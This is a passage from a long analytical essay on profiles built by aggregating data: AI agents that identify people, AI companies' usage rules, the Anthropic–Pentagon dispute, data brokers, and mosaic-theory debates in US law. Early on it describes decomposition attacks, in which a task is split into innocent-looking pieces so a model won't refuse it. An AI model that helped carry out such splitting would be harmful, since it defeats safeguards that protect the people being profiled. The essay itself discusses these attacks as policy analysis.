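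A similar instruction worked much better for Ko and colleagues, probably because their models had access to the whole task. In the innocent cases, the instruction reduced Claude 4.5's rate of identifying people from 77% to 7%, with little loss of usefulness. When the user named a target, the rate fell from 98% to 3%, but Claude's score for completing the task fell by more than half because it also refused legitimate comparisons. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but both suggest that a model needs access to the whole task to refuse it.

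Someone can deliberately hide a task from a model by splitting it into pieces the model won't refuse. The researcher Li did this before Lermen's team and identified six of 24 scientists from the same Anthropic interviews. Li's method is much closer to Ratzlaf's use of cashier's cheques than Hendry's original compiler was.

Judging the finished profile works better, and agents make this more practical than it used to be. A human compiler knows what is in a file by the time he finishes it, but an agent's file exists before any person has read it, so a final check could still remove Hendry's diagnosis before anyone learned it. But the same file can be fine for one reader and dangerous for another to have, as the biographer and the stalker showed. A sensible judgment therefore has to consider the task, meaning who is asking about whom, why, and what the answer would let them do.

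### What the companies forbid

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) set out red lines that include never facilitating mass surveillance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found these red lines unchanged. He also found that the description of the top-level rules, which no user or developer can override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. OpenAI also added a note instructing the model not to get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which should stop one agent from splitting a forbidden search among several others.

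According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and follow relevant social norms, which is similar to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. OpenAI has also said that it trains models to decline some requests for data about individuals "even if publicly available", so it doesn't treat public information as always acceptable to use. Neither statement is a specific rule about profiles, and much depends on judgment.

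OpenAI's rules for its customers are more direct. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy Aggregation and Profiling*, they ban using its services to aggregate, profile or distribute other people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. It is unclear whether the ban applies only when the individual pieces are private or sensitive, or also when only the combined result is. A race time and a fallen tree are neither, so the rule protects Hendry only if it covers harmless pieces that add up to something sensitive.

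Anthropic's wording avoids some of this difficulty because it describes the end product, a profile. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) tells customers not to "collect, compile, or analyze personal information to create profiles" based on people's protected or sensitive attributes. It also bars them from tracking anyone's movements or online activities without notice or consent. The guidance dates from March, and ConductAtlas records that Anthropic has since updated the general policy it illustrates, effective 12 November 2026.

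Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is addressed to its model, Claude, and relies more on character than on rules. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the things Claude should weigh. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for replying to all of them. This is partly meant to help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, but it can only do so if Claude sees enough of them.

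### Four people ask about Carol Hendry

Hendry applies to rent a flat, and the landlord asks an agent to find out everything it can about her. He has a legitimate interest in confirming her identity and whether she pays her rent. But if the agent also reports that she has multiple sclerosis, he could reject her because of it. US housing law generally forbids this, but she would struggle to prove it. Each lookup is harmless by itself, so only a judgment about the whole task or the combined result would catch the problem. The agent should report only what a landlord is entitled to ask about, preferably with her consent. Dana Pruitt also has a stake in this, because she might be the next applicant.

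The second request comes from a reporter, who has heard that Hendry's school buys its laboratory equipment from a company she secretly owns. The reporter wants company filings, purchase orders and any link between them. The agent would be compiling information about a named person, without her authorisation, to expose something she is keeping secret. OpenAI's rule, read literally, might forbid this if her business interests count as private. Refusing would be a mistake, because the public has a good claim to know. The agent can't confirm that the user is a reporter, but it has little need to, because a school's purchase orders would be of little use to a stalker. If the reporter then asks for Hendry's address and medical history, investigating the purchases no longer explains the request.

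A man asks an agent where his former partner lives now, saying he has a box of her books. A test based on the size or sensitivity of the file would allow the request, because the answer is one line long and most people's addresses aren't secret. Anthropic's exercise of considering everyone who might send the same message gives a better answer. Most of them may really have a box of books, but a few want to hurt someone, and the honest ones can ask a mutual friend to deliver the box. The agent should decline to find her address, and might offer to help write a message for the friend to pass on.

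He could try again the next day, posing as a landlord, or ask in separate conversations about storm damage, sycamores and house numbers. He might also buy the address elsewhere. Refusing him still helps, though it restores only some of the effort that used to protect her.

The last request, which is Hendry's own, shows most clearly why a profile shouldn't be judged by its contents alone. She connects an assistant to her calendar and mail and asks it to plan her June. The assistant can see the Thursday appointments, the pharmacy's messages and her entry for a 10K, and could infer her illness far more reliably than any stranger. The resulting profile reveals more than the stalker's, but it wrongs nobody, because she asked for it and already knows what it contains.

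Problems begin when information leaves the conversation. An assistant asked to move a parents' evening might tell the head teacher that Hendry is seeing her neurologist, to explain the change. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new guidance tells models to use what they know about a user without revealing private information. Hendry's inbox also contains a colleague's account of his divorce, which he never agreed to let a machine file. The company running the assistant may also hold some of this information. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes changes in July 2026 that added details about longer tasks and connected apps.

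### Who answers for the file

The person who asks for a profile chooses the target and the purpose, so he should answer for the whole profile even if he never opened any of the sources. The former partner can't blame the agent for looking where he sent it. The analyst in Ko's experiment, however, asked about spending and received a name. He isn't to blame for learning it, but he would be if he used it. The developer bears more responsibility in that case, since testing would have revealed that the agent does this.

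"The developer" may be two companies, one that trains the model and another that builds the agent around it. In Chen and colleagues' system, the surrounding software stored the growing file and divided the work into small steps. The model carried out each step, including deciding what to search for next. A company that sold such software for investigating named strangers would be in much the same position as Clearview, and could not plausibly deny knowing what the software was for.

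The model's maker knows less, though a single profile in that experiment used more than half a million tokens, nearly all of them about one person. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can detect such misuse reliably, because the steps look like ordinary summarising and ranking. To try, a company would have to track what each customer asks over time, and so build profiles of its own customers. It also cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers. One such model, Llama 3, supported the right name for 86% of the public figures in Du and colleagues' test.

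American law may offer little recourse to the victim of a false profile. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. A landlord who gets a profile of Dana Pruitt with links to race results has much more reason to believe it than the journalist had, so a warning at the bottom of the page would be a weaker defence.

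The sources of the data are the least responsible, but some are more responsible than others. A forum for people with multiple sclerosis, unlike the running club, knows that its members are ill and that many of them use pseudonyms. If it lets any visitor download years of someone's posts at once, it exposes its members to a risk it could easily reduce.

Publishers can also remove details that serve no purpose. Of 49 images that Chen and colleagues' agent collected in one set of runs, seven still carried hidden data such as the camera model or location. The team helped some volunteers request the removal of pages that had exposed them, and the publishers took down the originals and later the copies. Hendry could ask the club to print only her initials, but she would first have to find out that a list of race times was the page that exposed her.

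## Profiles built from bought and pooled data

The agents in those experiments mostly used pages that anyone could open. Far more revealing records about Carol Hendry are for sale. Her phone logs where she goes, companies she has never heard of log what she reads online, and her pharmacy's loyalty scheme logs what she buys. Government agencies hold other records, many of which the law required her to supply. Someone who can buy or pool these records can profile her without relying on clues like the fallen tree.

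### From a weather app to the Pentagon

Data brokers are companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it. Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe how brokers supply the government in a court brief, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). For example, the broker X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations directly to X-Mode, which sold them to military and other customers.

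Advertising is another source of data. When a phone loads an advert, software often auctions the space and sends every bidder details of the device, sometimes including its location. Losing bidders get these details too, and some companies have kept and resold them. On websites, cookies and tracking pixels tell outside companies which pages a person visits. Brokers can add shopping histories, credit files and public records.

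Location files usually list a phone under an advertising ID instead of its owner's name. But as with the aerial tracks over Baltimore, the address where the phone stays overnight is usually enough to identify the owner.

US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow any of those phones to see where else it has been. This is close to what the police obtained from Google in *Chatrie*, but without a warrant or a company insisting that users narrow the list of phones.

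The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying phone location data, including data from the United States, for two and a half years. It kept the American data in a separate database, which staff could search only with internal approval. They had received that approval five times, according to the memo. Other parts of the military have bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites a person visits.

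### Why buying has not counted as searching

The government's basic argument is that the Fourth Amendment limits what officials can force people to hand over, and brokers sell voluntarily. An officer may buy a newspaper without a warrant, so on this view he may also buy a database that any company could buy. A 2016 Defense Department manual accordingly treats information as "publicly available" if the public can get it by subscription or purchase.

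The agencies also read *Carpenter* narrowly. According to the ACLU and CDT, intelligence officials have argued that the ruling may not apply to some purchases, that intelligence work may be a special case, and that the seller's consent to the sale is enough. The last argument is doubtful. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. If Hendry has a constitutional interest in her location records, it isn't obvious why an app company can waive it for her. The government can reply that app users, unlike the hotel guest, often accept terms that let a company share their data, but few users read those terms.

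The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts how communications companies disclose customers' records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. In many cases, a company that can't give a record to an agency can give it to a broker, which can sell it to the agency.

In *Chatrie*, the Court did not decide whether agencies may constitutionally buy such data, because the police had compelled Google to produce the records. The ruling does weaken the claim that people give up their privacy by letting a company record their location. If the Court was troubled by the power to look up almost anyone's movements, the same concern applies to buying the data, which gives an agency much the same power. But the justices could still treat a voluntary sale differently. They will need a suitable case to decide the question, and few people are in a position to bring one because people seldom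 learn that an agency has bought data about them.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

Some frank criticism of these purchases comes from inside the government. In January 2022 a panel of advisers gave the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, a report on commercially available information. The panel thought the data had clear intelligence value, but it also found that the data could reveal intimate details and "can be misused to pry into private lives", as Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*.

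The panel observed that no government could have got permission to "compel billions of people to carry location tracking devices", but that smartphones had produced the same result without compulsion. This is a good reason to doubt that the lack of compulsion settles the moral question, since what officials can learn about Hendry doesn't depend on why she bought a phone.

In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a framework with extra safeguards for sensitive data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that each agency must ask whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a minimal amount of information about activities that reveal someone's "pattern of life". These are tests of aggregation because they apply to the dataset as a whole. However, each agency decides what counts as substantial and which safeguards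 to use.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

A public dispute over what the US government may do with bought data began in February 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told the company to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

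The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

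Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) made the aggregation argument directly. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, Amodei wrote, and AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up. (He also said that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is a separate argument.)

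Much of this data is not quite innocuous on its own. A month of one phone's movements is already an aggregate when the broker sells it, and even a single visit to a clinic can be private. But AI makes it much easier to combine different kinds of records, and to do so for everyone. During the Vietnam War, the US Army needed about 1,500 agents to watch domestic political groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Older software could join databases that shared a name or phone number, and language models can also use what people write, as the experiments with AI agents showed.

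Commercial data seems to have been a main point of disagreement. The New York Times reported that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but objected to its use for analyzing unclassified commercial data on Americans in bulk. The ACLU and CDT, who supported the company in court, said this raised questions about where the company had drawn its line, because the classified material can also include Americans' communications.

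### The government's case

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said no further restriction was needed because law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon doesn't count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. The two sides could therefore agree that mass surveillance was wrong and still disagree about almost everything that worried Amodei.

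Buying commercial data can help agencies find terrorists, criminals and foreign spies. Bang and Gallagher note that government task forces have warned for decades about falling behind rivals that use open sources, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to buy the same data. If the department can lawfully buy the data, it could fairly ask why it should analyse them with worse software.

It also had a good argument about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should settle such matters, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove the head of a software company, and a supplier with different politics might forbid a use that most voters want. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception,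 which an army would understandably dislike.

This argument would be stronger if elected representatives had set the limit. Congress has passed no general rule on buying data, so "all lawful uses" leaves much to the agencies' own lawyers, who have sometimes read statutes very broadly. For years, for example, the government treated records of nearly every American phone call as "relevant" to intelligence investigations. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios, in *AI's mass surveillance problem*, that it was bad for a democracy to have either the Pentagon or a company make these rules. That seems right, but until Congress acts, someone still has to decide how agencies may use bought data.

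A company can refuse to sell a service it thinks is harmful, and the government can buy from another company instead. Amodei accepted this and offered to help the department switch. But the refusal could not protect Hendry for long, because other companies were willing to sell. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, covering "lawful operational use" on its classified networks.

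### Punishment or precaution

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. The first law covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a military system. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government had conceded that the models were no riskier than any other company's. The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin held that the measures were unlawful retaliation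 for speech. She also blocked the president's order and the ban on contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law, upholding that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that Hegseth had acted reasonably and had not retaliated against the company for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Two of the judges had stressed at the hearing in May how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every company's models are unpredictable, so this alone can't explain why the department singled out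 one supplier. The majority could answer that this supplier had also insisted on restrictions the department thought dangerous.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The second designation stands for now.

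Neither court decided whether agencies may buy Americans' data or use AI to combine it. Lin's ruling was mainly about whether the government had punished a critic and exceeded a statute, and the appeals court's was about how far judges should second-guess a defence secretary. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the department can still buy Hendry's location history and analyse it with another company's model.

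### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Axios reported that the deal didn't explicitly prohibit the use of purchased data. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it was adding terms to bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The terms specify that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring using commercially acquired personal information.

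On paper, this answers much of Amodei's objection. An analyst who bought Hendry's location history in order to follow her would break the terms. The difficulty is with the words "intentional" and "deliberate". Agencies often buy worldwide datasets that mix Americans with foreigners, and the ACLU and CDT say the agencies describe the American part as unintentional. If a model searches such a dataset for foreign agents and flags Hendry because she changed her routine, the department might say it never set out to monitor her. The terms are also part of a contract, so Hendry couldn't enforce them herself.

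### Records the government already has

An agency can also build a profile from the government's own files. These are easier to combine than anything a broker sells, because many contain the same Social Security number. Suppose Hendry once applied for disability benefits. The Social Security Administration has her diagnosis, the tax authority has her employer and address, and the Department of Education may have her student loan records, all collected for good reasons.

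The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids a federal agency to disclose someone's record, even to another agency, without that person's written consent. Congress passed it partly out of fear that computers would let officials assemble files on everyone. But the act has about a dozen exceptions. The broadest lets an agency disclose a record for a "routine use", one compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record, if it has published a notice of that use. Few people read these notices, and agencies tend to word them broadly.

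In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, in which agencies compare whole databases to find the people who appear in both. These rules are unusual because they regulate combining records that each agency already holds lawfully. Agencies that match records to check eligibility for benefits, for example, must sign a written agreement that states the purpose, and a board in each agency must approve it. Before cutting someone's benefits, officials must normally verify the result independently and give the person a chance to contest it. But the law exempts many criminal and intelligence investigations and doesn't cover every kind of match.

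The Privacy Act can offer little help after agencies have shared a person's records, as a pilot named Stanmore Cooper found. He had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities, who would have grounded him, but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to get benefits. Investigators discovered this by comparing a list of about 45,000 pilots with the benefit records. Cooper pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued. A trial judge found that the agencies had broken the Privacy Act by sharing his records, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for mental distress, the only harm he claimed.

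The case is awkward for both sides because the match exposed a medical secret that neither list revealed alone, but also caught a man who had lied to the people responsible for air safety. Most defenders of data sharing have something like this kind of detection in mind. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing and consolidating unclassified records. The order's stated aims, detecting fraud and avoiding duplicated work, are sensible for a government.

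Officials have since pooled records for other purposes, especially immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the tax authority about some 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 addresses. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that this sharing was probably illegal and paused it. The health department also passed on data about people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. That December, Judge Chhabria, who had heard the writers' case against Meta, ruled that immigration officials could use basic details such as addresses from the states that had sued, but could not use health records for the time being.

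Homeland Security also connected its citizenship-checking system to Social Security records so that state officials could check voters in bulk. Officials can do this without suspecting any particular voter, and errors in old records can make citizens look like noncitizens.

The government already had all of these records, but who could use them and for what had changed. An address someone gave to get medical treatment may now lead ICE to their door, and others may avoid treatment for fear of the same thing. Staying away from a doctor is worse than staying away from meetings, which Germany's constitutional court worried about in 1983.

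### Brokers in court

Hughes, in *How AI Is Helping Legal Teams*, describes two lawsuits against companies that assemble profiles, both in the federal court in northern California. *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025) concerns a company that helps advertisers recognise the same person on different sites and devices, and *Gilligan v. Experian* (2026) concerns one best known as a credit bureau. The plaintiffs said the companies had tracked their web browsing, combined it with information from other sources, and built profiles that followed them across the internet. In both cases the judge refused to dismiss the claims.

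Combining the data matters to the legal argument because of an exception in the federal wiretap law. A company may usually intercept a communication if one party to it agrees, and a website that installs a tracker has generally agreed. But that consent is no defence if the company's purpose is to commit a crime or a tort, such as an invasion of privacy. The alleged invasion here was the later use of the data in profiles. The companies argued that they only wanted to make money, but a company can commit a tort for profit, and the courts said this motive was not enough to defeat the claim.

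At the stage of these rulings, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Neither ruling found that LiveRamp or Experian had broken the law, ordered either company to pay anything, or held that compiling a profile is always unlawful. The rulings also do not help Hendry against the man who read her forum posts, because the plaintiffs complained that their browsing was secretly intercepted, and he did not intercept anything.

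Still, the court treated the profile as more than the web addresses in it. In two other cases in 2026, against the advertising companies PubMatic and OpenX, the same court found that collecting device details and page addresses used to profile people was a privacy injury. It rejected the defence that the data were pseudonymous. Oracle had already paid $115 million in 2024 to settle claims about the profiles it sold, though a settlement sets no precedent. If such suits make profiles expensive to assemble, agencies will have fewer of them to buy.

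### Bills that would close the market

Members of Congress have tried to restrict the agencies directly. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Biden administration opposed the bill, objecting that foreign governments and private companies could still get the data that American investigators would lose. (A separate rule now restricts bulk sales to some foreign adversaries.)

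Two broader bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would also limit purchases. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) urged Congress to act on them before renewing the government's main power to intercept foreigners' communications. Just Security described legislation of this kind as still pending in summer 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

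The scope of a ban on buying what would otherwise need a warrant depends on the Fourth Amendment, so *Chatrie* may have strengthened such a ban. Before that ruling, an agency could have argued that it needed no warrant for two hours of someone's movements and could therefore keep buying them. That argument is now much harder to make for phone records, but agencies could still make it for licence-plate photographs, at least until the appeals courts rule.

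## Where to draw the line, and whether anyone can apply it

A ban on buying data that would otherwise need a warrant is only as clear as the rule on when a warrant is needed. Anyone who collects facts about Carol Hendry faces a similar difficulty, since nobody can name the page at which the man who compiled her file should have stopped. Lawyers call this a problem of administrability, meaning whether courts, officials and the people bound by a rule can apply it predictably.

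Orin Kerr, the best-known critic on this point, gave the mosaic theory its name in Fourth Amendment law in a blog post on the day the D.C. Circuit decided *Maynard*. Two years later he argued that courts should abandon the theory.

### Kerr's questions

Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, accepts that computers have upset the old balance between police and citizens. But he objects that judges who adopt the mosaic theory must answer many questions, and that its supporters have answered hardly any of them.

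Judges would have to choose a standard. In *Maynard*, Judge Douglas Ginsburg asked what a stranger could have observed. When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Jones*, Justice Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Justice Sotomayor asked whether the government could learn people's beliefs and habits "more or less at will". Kerr doubts that the public can answer Alito's question, since most people know little about real investigations and get much of what they believe about them from television. Under Alito's test, a popular drama about police with advanced gadgets could therefore narrow everyone's constitutional rights. Judges would also have to decide whether collecting data is enough to create a mosaic, or whether someone must also combine and analyse it.

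Courts would then need a rule for deciding which surveillance to count together. Suppose a court sets the limit at seven days of GPS tracking. If police set a tracker to switch on for one hour a day over four weeks, that could count as 28 days or 28 hours. The court would also have to decide whether to add five days of tracking to three more some years later, or five days by state police to another five by federal agents. Six days of GPS, three of phone-mast records and one of an officer watching from a parked car might count as ten days or as six. Seven days of tracking would also reveal far more about someone who drives all day than about someone who hardly leaves home.

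Even if a court finds that a search took place, it must decide whether the search was reasonable, which often depends on a warrant. A warrant must describe the place to be searched, and a mosaic search has no particular place, unless that place is everywhere the suspect goes. It is also unclear what the police should need probable cause to believe. In 2011 a federal magistrate judge in Maryland refused a warrant to track a fugitive's phone because the fugitive's current location was not itself evidence of a crime.

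Choosing a remedy is no simpler. Courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. If tracking becomes a search after seven days and the police continue for ten, a judge could exclude all ten days or only the last three. Evidence from day two is especially hard to rule on, because collecting it was lawful at the time. In *United States v. Luna-Santillanes*, three defendants in a heroin case shared three cars. Agents tracked one car for two months, another for a few days and the third for two days. A judge who treated all the tracking as one mosaic would have to decide which defendants could object to it.

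Kerr would rather have courts rule that a given kind of surveillance is always a search or never one. He points out that in *Katz* the Court did not distinguish between brief and prolonged bugging of a phone booth. If judges decide that a kind of surveillance is never a search, Congress can still restrict it, as it did after the Court refused to protect bank records and dialled phone numbers. Congress can also set an arbitrary numerical limit and change it later, which judges find hard to justify. Kerr expected judges to move so slowly that surveillance technology would become obsolete before they had worked out how to treat it.

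He was right about the speed, since the technique in *Chatrie* was obsolete before the Supreme Court ruled on it. But his grouping questions have caused less trouble than he expected. Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) examined 139 opinions that applied *Carpenter* to a new question about searches. The judges accepted that the amount of data matters in 71 of them, and did not reject the idea in the other 68.

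Tokson explains this by separating two versions of the theory. In the strong version, judges consider everything the government knows about a person. If officials already know that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels, looking at his utility bills might complete a mosaic. In the weak version, judges consider only how much data one kind of surveillance collected. Tokson thinks that the strong version is probably unworkable and that courts have applied the weak one without much difficulty.

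The weak version avoids most of Kerr's questions by not grouping different kinds of information. That makes it workable for phone records but useless for Hendry, whose file contained very little of any one kind: a race result, some forum posts, a review and a photograph of a tree. So Tokson's evidence shows that judges can handle additive wholes, but not whether they could handle complementary ones.

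### Four different complaints

People who say nobody could apply a rule against aggregation may have any of four problems in mind, and solving one can make another worse.

The boundary is vague, which is one complaint about it, but people can still decide the cases at either end. Four weeks of tracking is clearly a lot and ten minutes clearly isn't. No further fact would settle what to say about six days, just as no further fact would settle exactly how many grains make a heap.

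Another problem is that people get no warning before they cross the limit. The deputy in Oklahoma who looked up a Californian car couldn't know whether the system would return one sighting or fifty. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a 2021 survey of lower-court decisions, observes that officers may learn whether they needed a warrant only after searching without one. A sharper limit would not help, because even if a court had said that more than twenty sightings make a search, the deputy would still have had to look before he could count them. Software that showed the number of results before their contents would help a good deal.

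The third complaint is about splitting. Someone who knows the limit can repeatedly stay just under it, as Ratzlaf did with his cashier's cheques. A sharp boundary is part of the problem because people need to know where a limit is to stay just below it.

Finally, judges may decide similar cases differently. *Masterpiece or Mess* (Fairbanks, 2021) collected rulings on phone-mast records from the years after *Carpenter*. The highest court in Massachusetts set the limit at six hours, with little explanation beyond the value of a clear rule. A South Carolina court held that obtaining five days of records was a search, and a New York court held that obtaining two days was not. Another court, discussed in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, decided that three days was a search because it was hardly different from seven, but the same reasoning could be used to extend the rule to two days.

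Judges disagreed more because the Supreme Court hadn't said how to treat shorter periods than because of the mosaic theory itself. Judges who reject the theory also disagree with each other, as the conflicting rulings on roadside cameras show. Fairbanks also found that counting days doesn't consistently help either side. For phone records, judges who counted days gave people less protection than judges who treated any amount as a search, but for car trackers and cameras they gave more.

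### Footnote 9 and Alito's answer

In *Chatrie*, the government wanted police to be able to collect up to a certain number of hours of phone location data without conducting a search. The US Supreme Court majority responded in footnote 9 with questions that could have come from Kerr. It asked, "At what point, exactly, would a non-search become a search?" It also asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal agents investigating the same robbery would get six hours each. These questions raise both the vagueness and splitting complaints.

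Alito did not deny that a free period would raise such questions, but he blamed them on *Carpenter* and said the new rule "creates its own share of line-drawing problems". He asked whether someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments are protected, if phone locations are and bank records are not. Location data from Apple Pay records both where a phone was and a payment. One company may also sell phone service, maps, payments and shopping, and combine the data from all of them. No other justice joined this part of his dissent.

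Alito is right that the majority moved the line without getting rid of it, but the new line has advantages. A court has to classify Apple Pay only once, whereas a limit measured in hours can raise a new dispute in every investigation. An officer knows before making a request whether it is for phone locations, and gains nothing by splitting the request in two.

The drawback is that the law may give less protection to equally revealing records, such as card payments. The argument in footnote 9 is also weaker than it seems, because a free period could have clear cases at both ends. Alito thought two hours was "surely" too short to count, just as he had thought four weeks was surely too long in *Jones*. Still, a police force with a free period would have an incentive to use all of it.

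The majority followed the method Kerr recommends and treated one kind of surveillance as always a search, but Kerr would have reached the opposite result. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, Tokson's review of Kerr's 2025 book on digital searches, reports that Kerr still thinks *Carpenter* was wrong and would have left geofence data unprotected.

### Five cases for any line

The police are only one of the groups that a line might have to bind. Any candidate can be tried on the same five cases:

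- A neighbour on Alder Street has seen Hendry's car leave for the pharmacy every Saturday for years.
- A reporter spends three months on the purchases that Hendry's school made from a company she secretly owns.
- A city runs a network of 176 plate cameras.
- A developer's crawler copies much of the web, including a few hundred words about Hendry.
- A stranger's AI agent spends five minutes working out her illness and address.

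If the earlier arguments are right, a good rule would restrict the camera network and the stranger but not the neighbour or the reporter. For the crawl, it would mainly require the developer to secure and filter the stored copy.

| Line | Neighbour | Reporter | Plate cameras | Training crawl | Agent's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Restricts | Restricts | Restricts long records | Allows | Allows |
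| Number of people | Allows | Allows | Restricts | Restricts | Allows |
| Category of data | Allows | Mostly allows | Depends on the category | Restricts in part | Allows, unless it covers conclusions |
| Capability of the system | Allows | Allows | Restricts | May restrict | Restricts, whoever is asking |
| Purpose and use | Allows | Allows | Depends on the lookup | Mostly allows | Depends on the user |
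| Cumulative budget | Unworkable | Unworkable | Could restrict | Limits memorised text | Forbids |

### Counting time

In *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society*, Slobogin (2012) drafted a model statute governing police surveillance. Kerr says that nobody else had come as close to answering his questions. The statute is based on proportionality, the idea that more intrusive surveillance needs more justification. Police could watch a particular person in public for up to twenty minutes with only a legitimate purpose. Beyond that they would need reasonable suspicion, and after forty-eight hours, probable cause. Searches of company records would have their own rules. For surveillance aimed at nobody in particular, Slobogin relies on political process theory, under which the main safeguard is approval by a legislature that represents the people affected.

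Time limits like these largely deal with vagueness and inconsistent judges, because anyone can measure time. But outside police work, they give almost exactly the wrong results, because they restrict the neighbour and the reporter, who work slowly, while allowing an agent to learn just as much quickly. Hours of watching used to be a fair measure of how much a watcher could learn because the watcher had to be a person, but an agent can read ten years of someone's posts in half a minute.

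Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, in *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), tried to find the right duration empirically. They proposed that a mosaic exists once machine-learning programs can make accurate enough deductions about things that nobody directly observed. In one research competition, for example, teams had estimated people's gender from their location histories alone. Based on a review of such studies, the paper put the threshold at about one week.

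This limit is attractive because it would depend on what the data reveal. It also fits how identification works, since the share of people who are unique can stay low and then jump. But the limit would differ for each fact. A program may need a night to find someone's home, a week to guess their job and a month to guess their religion, and someone must choose what counts as "accurate enough". The limit would also fall every year without a new law, because better programs need less data. And the week is an average over people and facts, while a single visit to a neurology clinic could give Hendry away in an hour. Bellovin acknowledged in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) that Kerr was among the critics.

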